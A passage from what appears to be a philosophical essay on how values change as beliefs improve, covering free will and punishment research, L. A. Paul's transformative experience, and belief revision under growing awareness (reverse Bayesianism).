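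Only the revisionist view requires a full translation of the old value. On this view, $F$ combined a capacity to respond to reasons with a power to act without prior causes, and the new model contains only the first. The old value doesn't determine how to treat this case, just as an old taste for diamond didn't determine how to value carbon-14.

### Why choices seem to have no causes

Whether the ordinary concept has a libertarian part is a question about psychology. Greene and Cohen think it does, and that this part comes from how people understand minds. They describe a 1944 film by the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, in which a big triangle chases a little circle and a little triangle keeps getting in the way. Most viewers can't help seeing a bully, a victim and a protector. A patient with damage to both amygdalae, brain structures important for social understanding, described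 the film without any of this, although her sight and language were normal.

Greene and Cohen infer that people have one mental system for objects and another for minds, with different ontologies. The system for minds treats each mind as an uncaused cause. We therefore can't stop blaming a person while we see them as a mind, but we no longer see anyone to blame once we see them as a physical system. Greene and Cohen don't expect any solution to the problem of free will to fit both systems.

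Steven Byrnes, who works on neuroscience and AI safety, develops a similar idea in his 2024 essays *Intuitive Self-Models*. He argues that the brain learns to predict what it will sense, and because its own activity affects what happens next, it learns a model of itself as well as of the world. In most people, this model includes an active self that makes decisions without anything else determining them. If a cause comes to mind, such as hunger or a drug, the decision no longer feels as if the self made it.

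On this account, the sense of acting without causes reflects what a brain's simplified model leaves out. This weakens the libertarian's case, because people would have the same feeling in a fully mechanical world. The account has much less bearing on compatibilism. To resent the person who stepped on his toe, the passenger on the bus needs to believe that the person did it out of malice, and malice can have causes.

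Surveys suggest that the public is not consistently libertarian about free will. In 2007, Nichols and Knobe asked participants whether anyone in a deterministic universe could be fully morally responsible, and 86% said no. When other participants read about a particular man in that universe who kills his wife and children, 72% said he was fully responsible. *Folk Conceptions of Free Will* (Lam and Yeung, 2025) systematically reviews research of this kind.

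Eddy Nahmias, a philosopher who runs such surveys, thinks many people confuse determinism with *bypassing*, the idea that a person's beliefs, desires and decisions make no difference to what he does. Determinism doesn't imply this. If you choose salad because you want to eat less salt, your wish is one of the causes of your choice, whatever caused the wish. Nahmias and Dylan Murray asked people who had read about a deterministic universe whether its inhabitants' desires affect what they do. The participants who said no were mostly the same ones who denied that anyone there was free or responsible.

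This could mean that the confusion produces the denial. David Rose and Shaun Nichols argue the reverse, that people first conclude that determinism rules out real choice and then infer that choices have no effects. A correlation is consistent with both explanations. But Nahmias's point still matters for the experiments on blame, because a text that persuades readers of bypassing does more than teach them that choices have causes.

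### What people do after learning about mechanism

Greene and Cohen also predict that vivid pictures of how the brain makes decisions will gradually stop people caring about desert. Whether or not this happens, we would learn how human values respond to this kind of refinement, but not whether basic desert is an illusion or whether people are right to blame.

*Free Will and Punishment* (Shariff, Greene and colleagues, 2014) reports the most direct tests. The first was an online survey of 244 Americans. People who believed more strongly in free will gave more weight to retribution (a standardized coefficient of 0.24, or 0.16 after controls for politics, religion and other factors). Belief in free will was almost unrelated to the weight people gave to the benefits of punishment.

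The next three experiments were about a man who has beaten someone to death. In the full version of the story, he first has two years of treatment that almost certainly cures him, and both lawyers agree that more time in prison would neither prevent further crimes nor deter anyone else. This isolates retribution as a reason for prison. Participants chose a sentence on a seven-point scale, where 1 meant no prison after the treatment, 3 meant five years, 4 meant ten years and 7 meant life.

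| What participants read or studied | Participants | Average sentence rating | Average for comparison | Difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An essay by Francis Crick against free will, or a neutral passage | 46 students | 2.91 | 3.96 | 0.82 |
| Two articles on neuroscience, or on other science | 88 students | 3.10 | 3.83 | 0.45 |
| A ten-week neuroscience course, after and before | 34 students | 2.91 | 3.41 | 0.44 |

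Readers of Crick's essay chose about five years, and the others about ten. In the second experiment, readers of the neuroscience articles also blamed the man less, though still heavily, at 5.48 out of 7 against 6.03.

The course experiment doesn't establish that learning neuroscience made students more lenient. Students in a geography course also became more lenient, from 3.32 to 3.08, and although that drop wasn't statistically significant, neither was the difference between the two courses ($p = 0.64$). Shariff and colleagues also found that the neuroscience students' leniency was associated with how much they thought they had learned about the brain, but their grades in the course didn't predict it.

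Nahmias's worry also applies to the articles in the second experiment. They described brain-imaging studies in which people's actions were dissociated from their sense of consciously intending them. A reader could easily take this to mean that conscious intentions have no effect on what people do.

Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler reported in 2008 that people cheated more on a test after reading Crick's essay or similar statements. Buttrick and colleagues (2020), in *Many Labs 5*, repeated the experiment on the essay with 621 participants, using both the earlier materials and a clearer text with a better questionnaire. Cheating differed by 0.08 standard deviations between the groups, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.22. But the essays didn't change belief in free will either, so the experiment was a poor test of what happens when people lose that belief. More tellingly, participants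 who expressed less belief in free will were no more likely to cheat.

FORRT's *The Value of Believing in Free Will*, a page in an online record of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the 2008 findings, all as failures. Two of them come from the same Many Labs project, so the three are not independent. In *Not the free will worth looking for*, Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) also tried to weaken people's belief in free will and found no effect on moral behaviour, blame or punishment.

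The largest body of evidence is a meta-analysis of 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. Genschow, Cracco and colleagues (2022), in *Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences*, found that texts, statements and videos against free will do reduce belief in it, by 0.29 standard deviations, and raise belief in determinism by 0.17. They found no reliable effect on anything else:

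| Outcome | Experiments | Effect, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antisocial behaviour | 23 | 0.33 | 0.11 to 0.55 |
| Cheating | 8 | 0.39 | −0.12 to 0.91 |
| Punishment | 9 | −0.15 | −0.36 to 0.07 |

Small studies tended to find large effects and large studies tended to find none, as we would expect if researchers are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. When Genschow, Cracco and colleagues corrected for this, all three effects shrank to zero. They warn that the correction is unreliable with so few studies of cheating and punishment. Another of their tests found no clear evidence for or against such effects.

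A sceptic about the null results could put more weight on how little these texts change people's minds, and some arithmetic supports this. Suppose the link between belief in free will and retribution in the survey by Shariff and colleagues is causal and carries over to sentencing. A text that lowers belief by 0.29 standard deviations should then lower punishment by about $0.29 \times 0.24 \approx 0.07$ standard deviations. An experiment would need roughly 6,400 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting that, so the nine experiments on punishment can't exclude an effect that small. By the same arithmetic, the differences of 0.82 and 0.45 in the small student experiments are far too large to come from a modest loss of belief in free will.

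Genschow, Cracco and colleagues found that the texts also make people more fatalistic and less inclined to think of the mind as separate from the body. Fatalism, the belief that things will turn out the same way whatever anyone decides, is closely related to bypassing. Somebody who becomes more lenient after reading such a text may have learned about the mechanisms behind behaviour, or may have acquired a mistaken belief such as fatalism.

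Wanting to punish someone may also make people believe in free will. FORRT's *Free to punish* covers research on this question and records the one replication effort as mixed. The replicators did confirm that people ascribe more free will to someone who behaves immorally than to someone who does nothing remarkable. If wanting to punish does strengthen belief in free will, it could explain part of the correlation in surveys between that belief and support for retribution.

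A related finding has held up better. Oliver Genschow and others reported in 2017 that people who believe in free will are more inclined to explain others' behaviour by character than by situation, and FORRT's *Belief in free will affects causal attributions when judging others' behavior* lists a successful replication from 2024. This is a change in how people explain an action, which may come before any change in how they punish it.

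### How judges respond

Two experiments on professional judges seem to disagree. Lisa Aspinwall, Teneille Brown and James Tabery (2012) gave 181 American state judges a hypothetical case about a violent offender diagnosed with psychopathy. Some also read expert testimony about a biological cause of his condition. Those judges gave an average sentence of 12.83 years, compared with 13.93 years for judges who didn't read the testimony. The share of judges who mentioned any mitigating factor rose from about 30% to 48% with the testimony.

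Genschow, Rigoni and colleagues, in *Professional judges' disbelief in free will does not decrease punishment*, had 87 German judges read either Crick's essay or a neutral passage and then sentence offenders in ten cases. The essay lowered belief in free will by 0.56 standard deviations. Judges who read it gave an average sentence of 110 months, compared with 115 months in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

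The title of the German study claims more than its data support. By my calculation from the published figures, the 95% confidence interval for the difference of about 5 months runs from sentences 12 months longer to sentences 22 months shorter, which includes the American judges' reduction of 13 months. Genschow, Rigoni and colleagues find only weak evidence that there is no effect. They suggest that legal training may keep judges consistent, but these judges had spent an average of 16 years on private law and less than 3 on criminal law.

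The experiments also differed in that the American testimony was about what was wrong with one man, while Crick's essay was about everybody. A compatibilist would expect only the testimony to matter, because it might show that this offender is less able than others to control himself. Morse would add that a biological cause is no excuse unless it reduces rationality, and the judges already knew that the man was a psychopath. Some of them may have done what Greene and Cohen describe and blamed his brain instead of him.

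### How far values have to move

Shariff's story about the cured killer gives a rough measure of how far people give up retribution. In the story, the only reason left for prison after the treatment is that the killer deserves to suffer, so a retributivist who becomes fully convinced that nobody deserves to suffer should choose no prison. The students who read Crick's essay still chose about five years on average.

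They could have been inconsistent, but they could also have been unsure. Suppose each extra year costs 1.5 units in suffering and money. If the man deserves prison, the first year is worth 11 units, the second 10, and so on down. A juror who gives basic desert a probability $p$ should add the $n$th year whenever

$$p\,(12 - n) > 1.5.$$

If the judge is certain that offenders deserve punishment, he adds ten years to the sentence. If his confidence falls to 24%, he adds five years, and below about 14% he adds none. His sentences shrink in one-year steps as his doubts grow, although his utility function never changes.

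This case is therefore a less obvious counterexample to continuity than it first appears. The refinement is tiny in predictive distance, since the juror expects people to behave almost exactly as before, but it may be large in structural distance, since the new model has no place for uncaused choices. If the hard determinist is right about what the juror's values meant, the juror loses every purely retributive reason to punish. This would happen because his beliefs about freedom changed, and his fundamental values could have stayed the same.

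Continuity is a harder question for the revisionist, who has to decide how much of $r$ to keep when half of what $F$ stood for disappears. A small difference in how he understood desert before could lead to a large difference in how he punishes afterwards. Two jurors might always have used the word "desert" in the same way, because every wrongdoer they judged seemed both responsive to reasons and free of prior causes. They would find out that they had valued different things only when they had to separate those two properties.

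The order of learning may matter too. Greene and Cohen imagine a future in which every classroom has a brain scanner and children grow up watching decisions form, neuron by neuron. Such a child might never come to believe that choices are uncaused, and so would have no such belief to correct. An adult who learns the same neuroscience at fifty has already spent decades resenting people, and may have sent some of them to prison. The two could end up with the same model of the brain and still blame people differently. We can't tell from the experiments whether they would, because the longest one on punishment followed its students for only ten weeks.

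## Experiences that change what a person values

In her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul defines two ways an experience can change a person. An experience is *epistemically transformative* if it teaches a person what something is like, and she could not have learned this without having the experience. It is *personally transformative* if it changes one of her core preferences or the way she defines herself. Paul writes about experiences that are transformative in both ways.

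Paul (2019), in *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, reserves the term *transformative experience* for experiences that teach a person something new and, through that knowledge, change her personally. A first taste of durian is usually only epistemically transformative, since it teaches her what durian tastes like without changing her personally. A head injury might change her preferences without teaching her anything.

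In Paul's best-known example, Dracula gives you a single chance to become a vampire. You have toured castles in Romania and talked to his minions. A friend who is already a vampire tells you that drinking blood disgusted him at first, but he is sure you will be very happy. In *The Transformative Experience*, Paul tells a version in which the vampires drink only the blood of humanely farmed animals, and all your friends and family have converted and recommend it. You still don't know what being a vampire is like, and everyone who recommends it already has a vampire's preferences.

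Paul's real-life example is having a first child. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul (2015) compares a childless person to Mary, a neuroscientist in a thought experiment by Frank Jackson who knows all the science of colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Mary doesn't know what red looks like until she sees something red, so she can't tell beforehand whether the sight will delight or frighten her, or what that delight would feel like. Paul thinks that someone who has never held her own newborn is equally ignorant about parenthood.

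We can set out her argument like this:

1. To choose rationally, a person needs at least an approximate value for each outcome.
2. If she is choosing by what her life would be like, she can't value an outcome without knowing what it is like.
3. She can't know what a transformative experience is like before she has it.
4. The experience would also change the preferences by which she would judge it.
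5. So she can't rationally choose or refuse the experience on the basis of what it would be like.

The first three steps are enough for the conclusion. The fourth adds a separate problem. Even if she could foresee her life as a parent perfectly, she would still have two sets of preferences and no rule for choosing between them.

The conclusion applies both to people who stay childless and to people who become parents, but only if they decide by imagining what parenthood would be like. It does not apply to someone who decides based on population growth, for example, if that concern outweighs everything else.

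### Whether anyone can know beforehand

The philosopher Elizabeth Harman argues that people can have some evidence of what parenthood is like before they become parents, for example from bringing up a much younger sibling or watching a close friend become a parent. Others make a similar point about babysitting, and suggest that someone who has babysat could imagine parenthood by building on that experience in stages.

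Paul replies that a person who knew enough beforehand had already had the transformative experience when she looked after her brother. This reply protects the premise, but partly by definition, and it leaves open how many prospective parents are in Mary's position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* notes that the premise is safest for people who gain or lose a sense, since somebody born deaf has no similar experience to draw on.

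### Whether the value depends on knowing

Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, accept that Mary may not know what an experience is like, but think she can still estimate its value. They imagine a funfair with a Mystery Closet, which gives visitors an extremely rare experience for free. Thousands of people have tried it, and all of them valued it greatly. Mary has no idea what happens in the closet, but she would be foolish not to go in. Similarly, people who have never been tortured can rationally refuse to be tortured in exchange for a couple of dollars.

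These examples work because the people who have had the experience agree about it. If half the people who try durian like it and half feel slightly sick, Mary can still give each reaction a probability of one half, but whether she should eat it depends on her attitude to risk.

Dougherty and colleagues also warn that Paul's argument would apply to almost every decision. If Mary accepts a first date, there is a small chance that she will eventually have a child with the man. If she can't put a value on parenthood, she can't put one on the date either. Paul could try to restrict the argument to decisions where the experience is a likely result, but standard decision theory requires utilities for unlikely results too.

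Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, likewise argues that a woman who can't imagine motherhood can rationally rely on what mothers say about its value. But motherhood can change a woman's preferences, so a mother's report that she values her life is evidence of how a childless woman may come to feel about parenthood, not of whether parenthood is good by her current preferences. The same problem arises with becoming a vampire, since everyone who recommends it has already been changed by it, but not with the Mystery Closet, which doesn't change people's tastes as far as we know.

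### Treating one's own utilities as uncertain

Richard Pettigrew has spent more than a decade deciding whether to adopt a child. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), he argues that he doesn't need to know how much he would value being a parent, because decision theory already handles uncertainty. He can assign probabilities to his possible future utilities, as he would to tomorrow's weather.

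Suppose that surveys of parents show that 30% give parenthood a utility of −12, 60% give it 3 and 10% give it 10. If Pettigrew has no reason to think he is unusual, and is certain that his application to adopt would succeed, the expected utility of applying is

$$0.3 \times (-12) + 0.6 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 10 = -0.8.$$

If staying child-free has utility 0, he shouldn't apply, even though 70% of parents are glad they have children. But if only 20% of parents were in the unhappiest group and 70% were in the middle one, the expected utility would be 0.7 and he should apply.

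The calculation also works only if everyone's utilities are on Pettigrew's scale. Utility has no fixed unit, so a 10 on another parent's scale might be a 4 on his. He can learn from surveys how parents rank their options, but he needs a further argument to convert those rankings into numbers he can average.

Paul accepts that people can form probabilities in this way, but thinks that a person who chooses by them is alienated from the choice. She thinks a decision about who to become should come from the person's own point of view, not from statistics about strangers. Pettigrew answers that he consults the statistics because they are evidence about *him*, whereas someone who settles a moral question by following the majority learns nothing about her own values from their opinion. That seems right, but if parenthood would change Pettigrew's utilities, the statistics are evidence about his future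 self, and Paul could fairly ask why his present self should defer to that future self.

Sarah Moss, a philosopher who works on probability, objects for a different reason. She thinks rational decisions require probabilities that amount to knowledge, and that figures for a whole population often don't. Suppose half of all women who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who hasn't decided whether to have an epidural doesn't know that her own chance is 50%. This standard looks too strict. A 35-year-old man who buys life insurance also relies on averages for people who may differ from him in ways he can't rule out, and few of us would call him irrational.

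Pettigrew also questions whether a person needs to know her utilities at all. On one understanding, decision theory assesses only the choice, not how the person reached it. By this standard, someone who takes an umbrella just because Mary Poppins would have taken one has chosen rationally, as long as rain is likely and he hates getting wet. This would clear many parents of the charge of irrationality, but it doesn't help anyone still trying to decide.

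Paul suggests choosing by whether you want to discover what the new life is like and who you would become. A person can know how much she values discovery before she makes one. Pettigrew objects that discovering the taste of durian and eating durian are the same outcome, so that outcome keeps whatever other value it had. Ignoring everything except discovery is no better justified than ignoring everything except beauty. And someone choosing between parenthood and life in a religious order would make a discovery either way, so wanting to make one isn't enough alone to settle the choice.

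Paul and the sociologist Kieran Healy call having a child a leap of faith, in a summary that *My thoughts on L. A. Paul’s “Transformative Experience”* (2025) quotes and disputes. Edna Ullmann-Margalit, whose work on big decisions came before Paul's, suggests that people who can't choose such a change rationally can still go about it reasonably. For example, a couple can live together before they marry, which makes the change less abrupt and leaves them a way out.

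### What studies have measured

Paul's argument requires only that preferences *may* change, but how often they do matters to anyone deciding. There is better evidence about happiness than about values. Mikko Myrskylä and Rachel Margolis (2014) used large British and German surveys that interviewers repeat with the same people every year. They found that parents became happier in the years around a first birth, starting before the baby arrived, and then returned to roughly their earlier level. Older and better-educated parents gained more.

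A return to the old level of happiness doesn't show that values stayed the same. Pettigrew has seen some parents come to value time with a new child more than time with friends. A parent whose values changed in this way could lose most of her evenings out and still report the same happiness as before.

Anat Bardi and colleagues (2014) directly measured the values of new police recruits, students of psychology and business, and Poles who had moved to Britain. In each group, people's values suited the new setting early on, which suggests that they had picked it partly because of their values. The evidence that values then moved further towards the setting was clearest for the migrants, whose lives had changed most.

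In one of Pettigrew's examples, Aneri is choosing between the police and a conservation job, and she expects police work to make her value conformity more. But most real recruits may have valued conformity before they joined. If so, comparing police officers with conservation officers would greatly exaggerate how much the job would change her.

Jan-Erik Lönnqvist and colleagues (2018) found that new mothers' priorities shifted towards conservation values, such as security, tradition and conformity. This is a shift in emphasis among values that people already hold, a much smaller change than acquiring an entirely new set of values.

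Researchers can rarely produce transformative experiences, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, so some study events where people report having them. Daniel Yudkin and colleagues (2022) studied secular festivals and similar gatherings in the United States and Britain. They surveyed 600 people before the events, 1,217 during them, 1,866 within four weeks afterwards and 710 six months later. People's circle of moral concern widened with each day on site. Their generosity was high throughout and did not increase. The study did not randomly assign people to attend, and those most affected may have been the most willing to answer the six-month survey.

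Among experiences that might change what a person values, psychedelic sessions are the main kind that researchers can produce in a laboratory. Roland Griffiths and colleagues (2006) gave psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, to 36 volunteers who had never taken a hallucinogen. Two months later, 67% ranked the session among the five most meaningful experiences of their lives, and 79% said it had improved their wellbeing or life satisfaction at least moderately, compared with 21% after taking a stimulant. These results are self-reported, and most people can tell whether they have taken psilocybin.

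### New knowledge or just a new preference

None of these studies shows whether people changed because of what they learned. Paul thinks the new knowledge causes the change in values. On her account, once a parent knows what it is like to love her child, she can imagine possibilities she couldn't before, and these change what she wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia allows that the new knowledge and the new values may simply arise together from the same experience.

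Suppose a drug made a childless woman care about a particular baby as much as its parents do, but taught her nothing. (It couldn't give her any new feelings, because having one would teach her what it is like.) She would get up for the baby at three in the morning as readily as they do. If we asked what she had learned about the baby that made this worthwhile, she would have no answer, while the parents might think they had one.

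The difference matters for continuity, which compares the change in values with the change in the world model. A parent who has learned what it is like to love a child may have changed her model a great deal, even if she predicts other people's behaviour much as before. If so, a large change in her values is not a counterexample to continuity. The drug changes the woman's values without changing her model at all, which continuity would not allow. If parenthood works like the drug, it resembles the case of the firefighter who comes to prefer accountancy, and no rule for translating values into a better model would predict the result.

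The two explanations make different predictions about people who have little left to learn from having a child, such as the woman in Harman's example who brought up her younger brother. If knowledge causes the change, her values should have changed when she looked after him and should change less when she has a child of her own. If hormones or lack of sleep cause it, her earlier experience should make much less difference. Timing is weaker evidence, because a woman whose priorities shift in the first weeks of pregnancy, before she has met her child, may be responding to what she expects.

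An experiment could also give people a drug while preventing the experience. In 2023, Theresa Lii and colleagues gave ketamine or a placebo to 40 depressed patients who were under general anaesthetic for surgery. Both groups improved considerably and by similar amounts, which suggests that the patients' expectations caused much of the improvement. The trial measured depression, not values. But if psilocybin changed people's values as much under anaesthetic as when they were awake, it would be hard to argue that their values changed because of what the experience taught them.

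Even if knowledge causes the change, the new values might not be better. People can also learn what it is like to take heroin. Paul herself suggests that Dracula's kiss may distort a vampire's desires, in which case vampires could be sincere and still be bad advisers.

### Callard's dilemma

Suppose a person does want new values and sets out to acquire them. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, asks how that could be possible. She adapts a dilemma from Galen Strawson, the son of the P. F. Strawson who defended resentment:

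1. A person's new values either follow from her old ones or they don't.
2. If they do, she has only worked out what she was already committed to, so she hasn't really changed.
3. If they don't, they came from chance or from outside, so she didn't change *herself*.
4. So nobody can give herself new values.

Suppose a woman values her health and hates exercise, then learns that she needs exercise to stay healthy. If she comes to value exercise because she cared about her health more than she hated exercise, her old values determined the change. If she cared about her health exactly as much as she hated exercise, she could just as easily have given up on her health. Her coming to value exercise was then luck, unless another of her old values decided it.

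The philosopher Callard thinks the dilemma leaves out *aspiration*, in which a person works to grasp a value she can't yet fully grasp. Someone who wants to appreciate wine takes classes, copies people who know more and drinks a lot of wine she doesn't enjoy. Her reasons are *proleptic*, meaning that they partly rest on a value she will understand only later. She may go to a tasting because her friends are going, but also because she suspects she is missing something in the wine.

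Callard treats the later self as the standard for the earlier one, whereas the dilemma depends on the assumption that the earlier self has to authorise the later one. The learner measures her present taste against the taste of the person she is trying to become, and counts it as a failure where it falls short. She still goes to class because of what she wants now. The later self doesn't cause her to go, and only determines whether those wants are on the right track.

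Callard compares this to Neurath's boat, an image philosophers use for a person who must revise her beliefs or values from within, like sailors who rebuild their boat at sea. She points out that the sailors don't have to keep the same design, and could turn a rowing boat into a warship without touching land.

The standard set by a later self is easy to meet, though. A man might want to share the thrill that serious gamblers feel, find mentors, practise every night and come to care about little except the casino. The man he becomes would judge every step a success. Callard describes aspiration as a form of learning, so she could answer that he learned nothing, because gambling never had the value he now sees in it. But then the standard comes from facts about what is valuable, and the later self's judgment matters only if he has those facts right. Someone who doubts that such facts exist will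 see no difference in this respect between the wine lover and the gambler.

### Whether going slowly helps

Aspiration usually takes years, so it may seem less abrupt than becoming a vampire. Suppose the wine student attends 100 tastings. The money and boredom of each tasting count as 0.30 against it. Its value to her equals her current taste for wine, which starts at zero and rises by 0.01 with each tasting.

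Each evening changes her only a little, but going slowly does not make every step reasonable by the values she has at the time. The first 30 tastings are worth less to her than an evening at home, the thirty-first is worth the same, and only the later ones are worth more. If she considered only her present taste, she would stay at home on the first night. If her friends' company is worth more than 0.30 an evening to her, every tasting is worthwhile from the start, but good company at the casino would have had the same effect on the gambler.

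The hundred small steps also add up to the same change as one large one. If each lesson improves her model a little and moves her values a little, her values are continuous, but the final ones still don't follow from those she began with. Strawson's dilemma applies to each step as much as to the whole change. Going slowly therefore only spreads out the discontinuity that troubles Strawson, and Callard's answer has to depend on who sets the standard.

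A practical advantage of gradual change is that the student can stop after ten evenings if she dislikes what she is becoming. Love often allows this too, because two people can get to know each other before they take on a shared mortgage. Some changes are harder to divide into steps. Even a very dim red lamp would show Mary what red is like as soon as it was lit.

Callard thinks that becoming a parent is a less abrupt change than Paul suggests, because many people spend years thinking about it and learning what they can. They can also look after other people's children for a weekend and see how they feel afterwards, though this doesn't let them try out the continuing responsibility of being a parent.

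## Learning of possibilities never considered before

*Awareness growth* means coming to consider a possibility or distinction that was missing from one's model. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) gives the example of Columbus, who could plan for drowning, turning back or reaching India, but not for discovering a new continent. Someone wondering whether to have a child, by contrast, already knows that parenthood is possible.

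Conditionalization can't produce this kind of learning, because it removes possibilities from an agent's list and never adds any. Suppose Columbus gives drowning a probability of 0.1, turning back 0.3 and reaching India 0.6. No rescaling of these three numbers gives a positive probability to a fourth outcome, and if the evidence excludes all three, the rule tells him to divide by zero. (Theorems on which learners eventually agree usually assume a complete list from the start, so they don't cover this case either.)

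Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, use a film example to distinguish two kinds of awareness growth. Suppose you've only considered that tonight's film may be a thriller or a comedy, in French or German. If it occurs to you that the dialogue may be easy or difficult, each old possibility splits in two. Philosophers call this *refinement*, but *splitting* is clearer, since any improvement to a world model could be called a refinement. If it occurs to you that the film may be a drama, you add a wholly new possibility, which is called *expansion*.

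### Keeping the old ratios

Karni and Vierø's rule, *reverse Bayesianism*, says that awareness growth should leave the ratios between old probabilities unchanged. If $A$ and $B$ are old possibilities that exclude each other, and $P^+$ gives the probabilities after the discovery, then

$$\frac{P^+(A)}{P^+(B)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}.$$

Suppose Columbus gives the new continent a probability of 0.5. He divides the other 0.5 among drowning, turning back and reaching India in the old ratio of 1 to 3 to 6, so they get 0.05, 0.15 and 0.30. If he later rules out the continent, conditionalization restores his original probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, which explains the rule's name. When an existing possibility instead splits into several, they share its old probability.

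The rule doesn't determine whether Columbus should give the continent a probability of 0.5 or 0.01. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't supply an agent's starting probabilities either. That is fair, but Columbus has to choose a new probability after every discovery, not just once at the start as an ordinary Bayesian does.

They derive the rule from assumptions about choice. In their model, a state specifies what every available act would lead to. Two acts and two possible consequences make four states. Discovering a third consequence raises the number to nine, and discovering a third act instead raises it to eight, because each old state splits in two. For a new consequence, their main assumption is that if two acts have the same results as each other in all the new states, the agent's preference between them doesn't change. The ratio between two states' probabilities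 determines how much an agent would give up in one to gain something in the other, so if those trades stay the same, the ratio must too. A later paper, *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø, 2020), also lets a discovery rule out some of the old states.

### When the ratios should change

Suppose you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she said she had to work late. You conclude that they are having an affair rather than just being warm friends. Then someone suggests that they may be planning your surprise party. Steele and Stefánsson point out that this suggestion should make you less confident of an affair relative to warm friendship, even though you had already considered both. The example counts against the assumption that learning of a new possibility gives you no evidence about the old ones.

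Steele and Stefánsson find the same problem with splitting. Suppose you think a thriller and a comedy are equally likely, and then it occurs to you that the dialogue may be easy or difficult. The cinema's owner is rather simple-minded, so you give easy dialogue a probability of 0.8. If 70% of films with easy dialogue are thrillers, but only 30% of the others, the probability of a thriller rises from 0.5 to $0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.62$. A critic could say that you should have expected a simple film already. They answer that you had most of what you needed to infer this, but had not considered that dialogue varies in difficulty.

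An obvious repair is to keep the ratio between two old possibilities only when the discovery is irrelevant to how they compare. Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, tests a version of this repair with two cases. In one, you hear singing in the shower of a flat and think it must be the landlord or his tenant Bob, until it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. In the other, someone is about to toss a fair coin. You believe its tails side has a lion on it, until you learn that some coins have Stonehenge there instead. The table gives the new possibility a probability of 0.2 in both cases.

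| Case | Before | Sensible probabilities after |
|---|---|---|
| Singer in the shower | Landlord 0.5, Bob 0.5 | Landlord 0.4, Bob 0.4, other tenant 0.2 |
| Coin | Heads 0.5, lion 0.5 | Heads 0.5, lion 0.3, Stonehenge 0.2 |

Mahtani argues against the assumption that your old probabilities, together with the logical relations between the possibilities, determine which ratios to keep when you become aware of a new possibility. In one of her examples, you hear singing in the shower of a shared flat and think the singer is equally likely to be Bob, a tenant, or his landlord. You then realize there may be another tenant. Bob and the landlord should stay equally likely. In the other example, you expect a fair coin to land either heads or with its lion side up, then realize that some coins have Stonehenge in place of the lion. Heads should stay at 0.5, so the lion should become less likely than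 heads. The repaired rule keeps the ratio between the old possibilities in both cases, because the new possibility excludes both of them. If Stonehenge gets a probability of 0.2, the rule lowers heads to 0.4, which is absurd for a fair coin. The two cases need opposite answers even though their old probabilities and logical relations match.

Defenders of the rule can divide the change into two steps. First awareness grows and the old ratios stay the same, then further learning changes them. Steele and Stefánsson object that nothing seems to prompt the second step, since you get no new evidence after you think of the party. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, instead distinguishes revising what you are aware of from extending your beliefs to it. He argues that Mahtani's cases show we need a theory of the first before we can state a rule for the second. This diagnosis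 seems promising, because the cases differ in whether you have discovered another suspect or another design for the same side of a coin.

*The Nature of Awareness Growth* (de Canson 2024) defends ordinary Bayesianism by including a *catch-all* possibility that covers everything the agent hasn't thought of. All awareness growth then consists of splitting possibilities the agent already has. If Columbus had assigned a probability of 0.05 to "something else", he could have conditionalized when he saw an unexpected coast. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that "something else" has a definite meaning for someone who can't state the full range of possibilities.

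Mahtani suggests that people often have attitudes to possibilities they haven't consciously considered. News of another tenant hardly surprises you on your first visit to what looks like a shared house, but it astonishes you if you have stayed there many times. You hadn't thought of another tenant in either case, so something else in your mind must explain the difference.

None of these replies has settled how probabilities should change when awareness grows. Pettigrew (2022), in *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, still found no satisfactory account. According to a Stockholm University seminar abstract, Stefánsson and Steele argue that rationality hardly constrains actual awareness growth but strictly constrains how people may expect to respond to growth they anticipate.

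### Whether old outcomes keep their ranking

Reverse Bayesianism has a counterpart for values. Karni and Vierø assume that a discovery doesn't change how the agent ranks gambles over the old outcomes. These rankings fix a utility function except for its zero and unit, so the new function is the old one with extra entries. Dietrich (2018), in *Savage’s Theorem under changing awareness*, has a similar rule for every outcome $x$ that survives the change:

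$$U^+(x) = a\,U(x) + b, \qquad a > 0.$$

This is sensible in another of Karni and Vierø's examples, the arrival of syphilis in Europe. Suppose a man gives a night with his lover a utility of 10 and a night alone 4. He then learns of syphilis, gives it a utility of −500, and thinks a night with his lover carries a 2% risk of it. That night's expected utility is now $0.98 \times 10 - 0.02 \times 500 = -0.2$, which is less than 4, so he stays at home. Only his ranking of the acts has changed, since he still prefers a night with his lover and no disease to a night alone.

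The rule works less well for a novelist who values a friend's praise for her book at 8 and a quiet evening at 6. Then it occurs to her for the first time that friends may praise books out of politeness. She finds she values sincere praise at 10 and polite praise at 0. If $p$ is the probability that her friend is sincere, his praise is now worth $10p$. It still ranks above the quiet evening only if $p$ is more than 0.6, and wanting to keep her old ranking isn't a good reason to believe he is sincere.

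Karni and Vierø's model doesn't cover this case because, as Dietrich observes, it holds fixed how finely the agent divides outcomes. Dietrich's own model allows outcomes to split, but his rule for utilities applies only to outcomes that survive unsplit, so it doesn't limit the utilities the novelist may assign to the two kinds of praise. She also has to decide whether her original outcome survived unsplit. If "praise" always meant sincere praise to her, she has discovered a separate outcome and should keep sincere praise at 8. If it meant hearing kind words, she has discovered that her original outcome splits in two. Mahtani's cases have the same ambiguity, and the novelist's old utility function doesn't resolve it.

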